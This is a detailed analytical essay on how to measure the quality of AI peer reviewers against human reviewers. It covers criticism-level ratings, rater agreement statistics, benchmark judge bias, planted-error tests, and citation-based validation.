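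A reviewer's composite score is the share of their criticisms that were "fully positive", meaning correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. After rating the criticisms of a paper, each scientist also picked its best and worst human reviewers. GPT-5.2 averaged 60.0% across papers, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated humans. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two AI reviewers scored about the same as the top-rated humans.

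The table splits the composite into its three steps. Every column except the last pools the ratings from all papers, so the pooled composite differs slightly from the average per paper.

| | Correct | Significant, if correct | Enough evidence, if significant | Fully positive | Fully positive, average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 93.6% | 53.5% | 95.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |
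| Lowest-rated human | 86.0% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 29.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.9% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 58.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6% | 64.9% | 99.6% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82.6% | 65.5% | 94.8% | 51.3% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong roughly twice as often as those of the top-rated humans, but it scored higher overall because a larger share of its correct criticisms were significant. If that share had been the same as the humans', its pooled composite would have been 0.869 × 0.535 × 0.996, or 46%, slightly below the human figure.

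When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on only 48.6% of papers. Kim and colleagues think this fits well with the composite scores, but it's a weaker result for the AI. It is still a hard test, because the scientist picked the best of up to three reviewers after rating their criticisms, which favours whoever made the points that this scientist happened to like.

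### Five criticisms against ten

Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to report at most five criticisms, to include only significant issues and to avoid speculation. The human reviewers were writing for a journal editor and had no such instructions, so they could also list typos and small requests for clarification. These comments are useful to authors but lower the percentage of criticisms that are fully positive.

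The cap seems more likely to have helped the AI reviewers than to have hurt them, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar. A reviewer can raise the percentage of its criticisms that are fully positive by leaving out weaker ones. The average review by a top-rated human contained about ten criticisms, of which five were fully positive. GPT-5.2's contained about four, of which 2.4 were fully positive, so an author would have received about twice as many good criticisms from the human. If that human had submitted only five criticisms, chosen at random, about 2.4 of them would have been fully positive. With slightly better selection, three of the five would have been, matching GPT-5.2's 60%.

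The raters could also tell which criticisms came from an AI. The rating sheet referred to "AI Reviewer 1" and so on. Each AI criticism had a headed claim followed by quotations, with a paragraph of comment on each, while a human criticism was usually a single plain paragraph. This could have biased the ratings in either direction, because some scientists distrust AI and others may have been impressed by the quotations. A fairer test would ask humans for their five most important points and rewrite all the criticisms in the same format, much as King and Worthington did with whole reviews.

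### How firm are the ratings?

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82 for the same ratings. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. On average, each scientist marked 88.9% of the criticisms as correct. Kappa assumes that people rating at random would keep to those proportions, so they would agree with probability 0.889² + 0.111², or about 0.80. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the criticisms, that each guess is a coin flip, and that guessing is rarer when nearly all the labels are the same. With two labels, one of which makes up a share p of the ratings, its estimate of chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). Here that is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111,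 or about 0.20. The results are

kappa = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82

If the scientists had marked half the criticisms as correct, chance agreement would have been 0.5 under both measures, and both would have produced the same result. The results differ more as one label becomes more common.

AC1 avoids the paradox described in the introduction, where two reviewers agreed on 90 of 100 papers but had a kappa of −0.05. Their AC1 would be 0.89, which hides the fact that they never agreed on a paper to accept. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rare label is "incorrect", the one that matters for deciding whether AI reviewers make more mistakes than humans. Separating the human criticisms from the AI ones shows how well the scientists agreed on that label.

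| | Both said correct | They disagreed | Both said incorrect | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human criticisms | 470 | 87 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI criticisms | 273 | 42 | 25 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| All | 743 | 129 | 36 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

When one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only 20% of the time for human criticisms and 54% for AI criticisms. Kappa reflects this difference, but AC1 is almost the same for both groups. One likely reason for the gap is that the AI reviewers quoted the passages they objected to, which made their mistakes easier to confirm. Human criticisms were often vaguer, and scientists had instructions to count unclear points as incorrect.

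The finding that AI reviewers make more mistakes therefore looks solid. The two scientists agreed in rejecting 7.4% of the AI criticisms but only 1.9% of the human ones. That gap is much wider than in the individual ratings, which rejected about 14% and 10%.

The scientists agreed less about significance. When both thought a criticism was correct, they gave it the same rating on a three-level scale of significance 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. The kappa is somewhat better than the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers' verdicts, although kappas from different scales aren't strictly comparable.

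A preference shared by the scientists could explain GPT-5.2's lead, but random disagreement about significance can't, because it mostly averages out over hundreds of ratings. If most of the scientists consider a criticism more significant when it comes with quotations and confident prose, a second rater with the same preference would agree with the first, and the preference wouldn't show up in the agreement figures.

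### Criticisms that no human raised

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that humans had also made. They rated fewer of the AI-only criticisms as significant.

A chemistry paper described its changes to drug molecules as "stereo-controlled", meaning that the method determined the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms in the product. GPT-5.2's criticism was that the authors hadn't reported how much of each possible arrangement they obtained. The scientist who rated this criticism confirmed that the problem mattered for a particular compound and noted that the human reviewers had missed it. A human expert could therefore verify that the AI had done better than the human reviewers in this case.

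An AI that finds something three people missed isn't necessarily superhuman, since a fourth person might have found it too. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in a second human's review of the same paper. In panels of three humans, about 45% of the criticisms were raised by only one member. By this measure, an extra human adds at least as much new criticism as an AI does.

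AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. When both reviewers were AIs, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% when both were humans. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because they fall as reviews get longer. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they make ten each and share five, 5 of the 100 pairs match, or 5%, even though they still share half their criticisms.

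The gap is smaller in panels of three, where about 76% of AI criticisms and 55% of human ones matched a criticism from another member. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and false matches probably inflate the human figure more, because each human criticism has more others it could be wrongly matched with. The true difference therefore probably lies between the gaps in these two comparisons.

The repetition matters to anyone considering replacing a whole panel with AI. Three human reviewers averaged 3.9 criticisms per paper that were fully positive and that nobody else on the panel had made. Two humans and one AI also averaged 3.9, and gave the author fewer criticisms to read in total. Three AI reviewers averaged 1.8, partly because they repeated each other and partly because of the cap.

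### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model is impractical, so Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into an automatic test called PeerReview Bench. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that another AI rates as fully positive. Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. The overall score, F1, is their harmonic mean. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, the best of twelve models was Claude Opus 4.5, with a precision of 75%, a recall of 38% and an F1 of 51%.

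Kim and colleagues conclude that there is substantial room for improvement, but recall is a poor measure of how much. The typical paper has eight human criticisms, so a reviewer limited to five can't cover them all unless some of its criticisms match more than one of the human ones. Human reviewers cover only about a quarter of one another's criticisms, so a recall of 38% isn't obviously worse than a person's would be. An AI that found five serious errors no human had noticed would have a recall of zero, and so an F1 of zero.

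Noise in the original ratings also affects the lists. Kim and colleagues define the lists as criticisms that two scientists rated fully positive, but only 27 papers had a second rater, so most of the lists must depend on one person's opinion.

Precision has a different problem. On the 908 criticisms with two human ratings, the AI judges agreed with a scientist about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But on significance, the AI judges agreed with one another 85–89% of the time and with a scientist 54–65% of the time. They seem to share a standard of importance that scientists don't. We can see the effect by comparing the benchmark's precision with the scientists' ratings of the same three models.

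| | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark used a slightly newer version of the reviewing software and left out four papers, but neither change seems likely to explain why GPT-5.2's score rose by 29 points and Gemini's by 3. Kim and colleagues warn that a judge may be unreliable when it rates models from its own family, and their results show that sharing a family can raise or lower the ratings.

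The same caution applies to CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a web page for a reviewing tool the same team built. It reports 95.5% precision for the tool and 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. Both figures come from the AI judge, and the Stanford system's recall was slightly higher.

### Rating whole reviews

Many studies ask people to rate a whole review instead of its individual criticisms. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such ratings are at NeurIPS 2022, where 7,740 authors, reviewers and chairs rated 9,870 reviews on a seven-point scale.

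When the same two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties and depending on the criterion. If they had guessed, they would have disagreed 50% of the time. Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed about 25% to 30% of the time on the same measure, so judging reviews is about as noisy as judging papers.

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for paper scores. After they subtracted each person's general harshness, the quality that raters agreed on accounted for about 41% of the variance in ratings of reviews, compared with 50% for the paper scores in 2014.

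Their study also included the padding experiment that Shah described. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and spelling out answers to multiple-choice questions. Each of 458 people saw either the original or the padded version of one review. Padding raised the overall rating by 0.56 points. On separate five-point scales, it raised scores for how well the review covered the paper by 0.83 points, and even scores for how well the reviewer had understood the paper by 0.25.

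Authors had a larger bias. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other people had rated about equally. In each pair, one review recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The paper's authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher.

Such ratings still contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and tended to give higher ratings to reviews that identified more of them. But a half-point gap between AI and human reviews could easily come from differences in length or tone.

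### The AAAI and BMJ results

The AAAI-26 survey found gaps of about that size. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated AI and human reviews on nine qualities using a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than human reviews did (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and made more unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

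Both biases that Goldberg and colleagues measured would have favoured the AI. Its reviews were longer than respondents wanted, and they never recommended rejection, so authors could resent only the human reviews. On the same −2 to 2 scale, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated favourable reviews about 1.0 to 1.3 points above unfavourable ones, a larger difference than any of the gaps at AAAI. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher raters in general, pooling all the ratings would increase the AI's lead. Biswas and colleagues found a smaller preference for the AI reviews among reviewers and chairs than among authors. Respondents chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews were the AI's.

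The complaints are more convincing, because neither length nor the lack of a verdict would make people believe that the AI made more technical errors, and Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers made more of them. The complaint about minor issues seems to contradict their finding that AI criticisms were more often significant, but the instructions probably explain the difference. The AAAI system wrote a detailed list of weaknesses, while Kim and colleagues asked for no more than five significant ones. The prompt may therefore account for much of their AI reviewers' lead on significance.

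Whether a review changed anyone's mind is a tougher test than whether it was good. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results from a much smaller pilot at the medical journal *The BMJ*. The pilot compared 25 AI reviews with 10 human reviews of five submissions. An experienced editor rated each review on eight questions, each with a five-point scale. The AI reviews scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), on comments about writing and presentation (3.72 against 1.80) and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00).

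These gaps are larger than the effect of padding, so length alone probably doesn't explain them. But they reflect one editor's opinion of reviews of five manuscripts. Alahdab and colleagues plan to add a second editor and cover 200 submissions, which would show whether another editor agrees. Even then, a high rating for constructiveness wouldn't establish that the criticisms were true.

### Truth and importance

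The scientists' comments in Kim and colleagues' study show which disputes a closer look at the paper can settle. The researchers sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 categories. The most common complaints were that the AI ignored the norms of the field (54 comments), made excessive demands (46), claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it (37), repeated other AI reviewers (28) or was vague or long-winded (24). Less common complaints included misread figures and invented quotations. The counts can't establish Kim and colleagues' claim that humans don't share these weaknesses, because the researchers sorted only the comments about AI reviews.

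A claim that something is missing from a paper is easy to check. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied that lines 489–496 described the correction. Anyone can check this by reading those lines, without deferring to the more eminent expert. The two scientists who rated each criticism reached 85.8% agreement on correctness without seeing each other's reasons. Letting them exchange reasons would probably raise agreement, because they could point each other to facts about the paper. This is an advantage over verdicts, where discussion between reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 barely increased agreement between the committees.

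The facts about a paper often don't settle whether a criticism of it is important. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. Their disagreement was about how much detail a paper should include.

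Experts usually know their field's norms better than an AI does, but the norms can be bad. One scientist dismissed an AI criticism with the words "Unfortunately, still common for physics community." Another discounted an objection about statistical rigour partly because machine learning researchers no longer care much about it. Kim and colleagues count both comments as evidence of AI weakness. But the AI may have been right that the practices were unsound, and a reviewer who correctly criticises a practice the whole field accepts will get low ratings from that field's experts.

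Testing can sometimes settle whether a criticism is important. One criticism generated by Gemini 3.0 Pro was that a paper used too simple a model to analyse its microscope measurements. The scientist agreed, but thought that a better model would only narrow the error margins and leave the main findings intact. Someone could test that by rerunning the analysis. If the main findings changed, the criticism was important, even if the raters had thought otherwise. This works for flaws that might overturn a result, but it requires redoing some of the research. It can't settle whether the result was worth having.

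Rating criticisms also can't reveal errors that every reviewer missed. An AI reviewer could make five true and important criticisms of a paper and score 100% while overlooking the error that invalidates the paper's conclusion. Counting such misses requires papers with known errors.

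## Can papers with known errors provide an answer key?

A researcher who plants an error in a paper knows one thing a good reviewer should find. The researcher takes a paper that seems sound and alters it so that a main claim no longer holds, for example by breaking a step in a proof. Reviewers read the altered paper without knowing what has changed, and the researcher counts how many notice the error. Giving reviewers the original paper as well shows how often they report errors that aren't there. Disagreement among reviewers doesn't limit the score a reviewer can get on this test, since a perfect reviewer would find every planted error.

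In tests of this kind, human reviewers miss most planted errors, while the best AI reviewers now find most of them. But researchers have rarely tested people and AI on the same papers, so the evidence that AI does better is weaker than those two results suggest.

### What human reviewers miss

Medical journals ran these tests long before language models could review papers. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers made little difference.

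Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors. Over 60% of them noticed that the trial's assignment of patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Some of the disagreement between their verdicts therefore probably came from errors that only some of them had noticed, and a better reviewer could fix that kind of disagreement.

These counts can understate what reviewers noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that he once planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of the 300 replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. That was a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, but it would have scored at most three out of eight.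 If an AI reviewer is told to list every error, a fair comparison would give human reviewers the same instructions.

Known errors can also expose a bias that reviewers share. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher.

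### Three errors at a machine learning conference

Shah described a similar experiment at the session that Khuong and colleagues organised. His team wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. With the program chairs' cooperation, they put them through the normal review process of a leading AI conference and collected 79 reviews.

Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports the results for human reviewers from another of Shah's talks. Fifty-four reviewers did not comment on the part with the error, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked fishy. Makkuni's article, in a student newspaper, attributes these figures to the version with the most obvious error, but they account for 74 of the 79 reviews, which would leave at most five for the other two versions. Even if the five unexplained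 reviews all questioned the error, only 6 of the 79 reviewers (8%) did.

GPT-4 found one of the three errors every time. It found another only when the researchers directed it to the relevant section, which shouldn't count as a success because telling a reviewer where to look removes much of the work. It never found the third. On the first error, GPT-4, now several generations old, probably did better than nearly all the reviewers. But three versions of one paper are too few to show how it compares with reviewers in general, which Shah lists as an important limitation.

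### What newer AI reviewers find

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Shah, scaled the method up to 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error, using papers accepted at ICML 2025. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, listed the main claims of each paper and then rewrote passages so that one claim failed. To remove easy errors, the researchers told a fresh copy of the same model that the paper contained an error and discarded the error if the model found it. This step eliminated about half of the errors that reached it. Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first.

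GPT-5 did best. The planted error was among its ten passages in 39.1% of cases, among its first three in 19.2%, and was its first choice in 9.0%. These errors had passed a filter designed to select hard ones, so the figures don't estimate the share of all errors that GPT-5 would find. The models also didn't have to explain what was wrong, so some may have picked the right passage for the wrong reason.

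Tests of newer models have produced much higher figures, though on different errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and counted an error as found only if the reviewer quoted the right passage and explained the problem. The best system, OpenAIReview, checks a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. Using GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for a single prompt to the same model. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them.

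The models in these tests missed different errors. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted, and all the systems that Litvak tested found 93 of 100 between them. In Litvak's test, three runs of the same model found no additional errors. A panel of different models therefore seems more useful than repeated reviews by one.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a slightly misquoted value, to blatant, such as a reversal of a cited paper's conclusion. Their own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, uses several models, checks mathematics and numbers with software, and reads the cited papers. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving each model two prompts, one a single sentence asking for a referee report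 and the other 978 lines of instructions.

| | Astrophysics errors found | Machine learning errors found |
|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
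| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The weaker models' performance depended heavily on their instructions. Changing only the instructions raised Gemini's detection rate on machine learning papers from 11% to 51%. Human reviewers might also find more errors if someone told them exactly what to check.

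The last two rows suggest that matching human verdicts is a different skill from finding errors. The Stanford reviewer's scores predict a human reviewer's score about as well as another human's do, yet it found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did with a one-sentence prompt. It reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, which may explain part of the gap. OpenReviewer-8B learned from about 79,000 human reviews, but that didn't teach it to find these errors. It found almost none, which may be partly because it is a small model.

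None of these four projects measured how many of the same errors human reviewers would find. We can't compare the 30% in the *BMJ* experiment with the 71% in Litvak's, because the errors may differ in difficulty. A direct comparison wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that people find 30% of the errors and an AI finds 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it must again be about 2.8 times its standard error, which requires

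2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

attempts by people and as many by the AI. The true number would be somewhat higher if each paper contained several errors, since a reviewer who reads carelessly will tend to miss all of them.

### Finding an error and confirming it

The main advantage of this approach is that many errors are hard to find but easy to confirm. Shah's slides include an example from a set of short papers in which he and a colleague planted errors. One paper claimed, as an immediate implication of an earlier result, that the probability that an estimate exactly equals the truth converges to 1. If the earlier result was only that the estimate gets closer and closer to the truth, the claim doesn't follow. For example, with more tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads gets closer to one half, but the chance of getting exactly half heads falls from about 8% with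 100 tosses to 0.8% with 10,000.

A busy expert could easily miss the error in that sentence. But once a reviewer offers the coin as a counterexample, the expert can see that the inference is wrong. An AI can therefore prove that it saw something the experts missed, even if they had all agreed that the paper was sound. A correct demonstration of the error in Shah's paper would still be valid even though 19 reviewers endorsed the flawed part.

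Some direct evidence suggests that people agree on errors once they know about them. Xi and colleagues had pairs of machine learning researchers judge whether 58 of the planted errors were valid, and each pair agreed every time. But 57 of the 58 were valid, so two people who accepted everything would also have agreed every time. A harder test would mix real errors with convincing false ones.

AI reviewers already raise many false mathematical objections. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave AI reviewers the original papers, their automated checks classified 30% of the mathematical objections as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Confirming an alleged mistake in a long proof can take an expert hours. Some errors also remain debatable after someone points them out. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid,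 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous, even though they knew exactly what had changed in each paper.

### Recall and precision

A reviewer that flagged every sentence as wrong would find every error, so a test also has to count false alarms. Recall is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's alarms that point to real errors.

Suppose 50 papers contain 100 planted errors, and a human and an AI both review all 50. Experts then check every alarm.

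| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 60 | 300 |
| Planted errors found | 30 | 70 |
| Real errors that nobody planted | 20 | 110 |
| False alarms | 10 | 120 |
| Recall of planted errors | 30% | 70% |
| Precision if only planted errors count | 50% | 23% |
| Precision after experts check | 83% | 60% |

The AI has better recall but worse precision than the human. Which one is more useful depends on how long checking takes. The AI raised 240 more alarms and found 130 more real errors. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the extra ones take 60 hours, or just under half an hour per additional error. That is worth the time if the errors are serious, but not if most are typos.

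The table also shows why a planted-error test can't measure precision without expert help. The original papers probably had errors of their own, and a reviewer who finds one gets no credit for it. Counting only planted errors makes the AI's precision look like 23% when it is really 60%.

Systems with high recall in the published tests often raise many alarms. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, in finding its 71 errors, and he didn't measure how many of the other comments were correct. The eleven systems he lists made 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates, so an author who pooled them would have had hundreds to sort through. The benchmark by Kim and colleagues, which measures recall against human criticisms instead of planted errors, shows the same trade-off. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5.2 (93.8% against 88.9%) but lower recall (26.6% against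 32.3%).

Zubeldia and colleagues tried to measure false alarms by having other models and software check only the clear claims of error that each AI reviewer made about the 30 original papers. Most of the capable systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and SKEPTHICAL's were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. But alarms that the judges found ambiguous didn't count as false. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module also checked the mathematical alarms, and it may tend to confirm its own claims. The only check against a human judge covered detection in one paper.

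### Errors that authors made themselves

Researchers can avoid artificial errors by collecting papers that contain real ones. Xi and colleagues describe two sources: preprints withdrawn from public archives, and PubPeer, a website where people anonymously question published papers. Authors who withdraw a preprint usually give a reason, but they often don't identify the exact error, and the paper may contain others. Critics on PubPeer may have misunderstood the paper. Sorting the good cases from the bad takes a lot of work, and one team that did so ended up with 91 errors in 83 papers.

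A test built from errors found after publication is also biased against human reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 errors before publication, and an AI would catch any given error 30% of the time. The AI would find about 9 of the 30 errors that reach print. The original reviewers missed all 30 by definition, so the AI looks better despite having less than half their recall. A fair test would need new human reviewers who hadn't heard about the errors. Even then, the test would include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

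Another option is to run an AI reviewer on ordinary papers and check how many of its criticisms are correct. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, where it produced 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge labelled 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed.

These figures don't show what share of the alarms were real, because users voted on only 2.5% of them, and the users who voted may not be typical. Users also marked 1,348 comments as resolved, but they resolved comments they disliked more often (41%) than comments they liked (24%), so many were probably clearing away bad comments instead of fixing mistakes. Having experts check a random sample of the alarms would give a much better estimate.

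### Are planted errors realistic?

A reviewer's recall on planted errors predicts its recall on real ones only if the two kinds of error are similar. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found about 80% of the numerical errors and 18% of the citation errors, so its overall recall could be high or low depending on which kind is more common. The mix of errors also affects which AI reviewer scores best. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run its own calculations, found more of the numerical errors than SKEPTHICAL (91% against 80%) but fewer of the citation errors (27% against 47%).

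Nobody knows the mix of errors in real papers. Litvak suggests using the AI reviewers to estimate it. If they find only 10% of the planted errors of some kind, we could estimate that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that kind as the reviewers find. But this assumes that real errors of that kind are as hard to spot as planted ones, and it fails completely for errors that no AI ever finds.

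Planting an error can also leave clues. If someone changes a number in the abstract but not in the results table, a reviewer can catch the mismatch without understanding the science. An author who makes a mistake early in a calculation will usually carry it through, so the later numbers are all wrong but consistent. Xi and colleagues let their models alter several passages at once to keep the paper consistent. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models quickly found them, and he had to start again with subtler ones.

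Language models used to plant errors may also choose mistakes that other models find easy to notice, which Nguyen and colleagues warn would make AI reviewers look better than they are. The filter that Xi and colleagues used tends to have the opposite effect, because it discards any error the planting model can find. All five of their models, including GPT-5, found fewer of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini, perhaps because GPT-5 discarded more of the easy ones. Whatever the reason, the score depends on which model planted the errors, and errors written by human experts would be a useful check.

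An AI may also have been trained on the original paper and could detect the change from memory. If the error led to a retraction, the training data might even include the retraction notice. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this by using papers posted after the training cutoff of every model they tested. That solution is temporary once the altered papers are public, because later models could be trained on them. Litvak published his anyway, arguing that other researchers can repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

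### Flaws with no wrong sentence

The seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one case, he deleted a psychology paper's statement about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Every remaining sentence could be true, so a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

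A missing statement is still a specific flaw that a researcher can plant by deleting text. It's much harder to plant a bad research question. A paper might prove a correct theorem under assumptions that never hold in any case people care about, or carefully measure something that doesn't matter. The researcher would have no original sentence to alter and no agreed list of what a reviewer should have said. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance and missing controls for this reason.

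This omission probably favours AI reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments that people and AI systems made on the same conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. Human reviewers miss things here too, and Schroter and colleagues warn that they are particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. Shah writes that peer review is meant both to ensure that published research is rigorous and to select the research that is better or more interesting. An AI reviewer could find every planted error and still be no better than the NeurIPS committees at selecting research.

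## Can later results show who judged better?

Later results can show who judged better if the judgement was a prediction and somebody then observed the outcome. Boudreau argues that reviewers are always predicting to some extent, because even a finished paper's correctness may become clear only after other scientists try to replicate it or build on it. These outcomes don't depend on a panel's opinion of the paper, so they can show whether an AI predicts better than experts do. In some tests of predicting experimental results, AI already has. But predicting what a study will find is a different skill from judging whether its measurements mean what its authors think.

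### Did the papers that reviewers liked get more citations?

NeurIPS 2014 sent some of its submissions to two committees. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the conference's submissions. They compared each paper's average review score with log₁₀(1 + citations), a scale on which going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 ± 0.049, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22 ± 0.038. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

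Part of the reason for the low correlation among accepted papers is that the conference had already selected them largely by score. Suppose scores correlate with citations at ρ across all submissions, and selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was. The correlation within the selected group is then

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of scores is about 0.49 times that of all submissions among accepted papers and 0.73 times among rejected ones. A correlation of 0.30 across all submissions would then fall to about 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches the actual figure, and to about 0.15 among accepted ones, where the actual figure is only 0.05. That gap may be due to chance. It could also arise because area chairs accept a paper with mediocre scores only if they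 see other merits in it, which would make the low-scoring accepted papers unusually promising.

Studying accepted and rejected papers together would avoid this problem, but acceptance itself brings a paper attention, which would make reviewers look like better judges than they are.

Reviewers separately predicted whether a paper would have a major impact, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. Alternatively, reviewers may feel most confident about popular topics, where more people could cite the paper.

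Citations measure attention better than quality. Few people are likely to cite an excellent paper on an obscure topic, and a flawed paper on a popular topic may get citations from its critics. Authors can also influence citation counts. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own ICML 2023 submissions predicted citations over the next 16 months better than review scores did. This may be because authors know which of their papers is best, but they can also promote the one they like most.

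### AI and human scores as predictors of citations

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 126 ICLR 2025 submissions. The average human score had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations. The best AI method, which had GPT-4o-mini score papers in groups of five, reached 0.380. Averaging about four reviewers raises the human figure, but by the same arithmetic as before, a single reviewer would still reach roughly 0.50.

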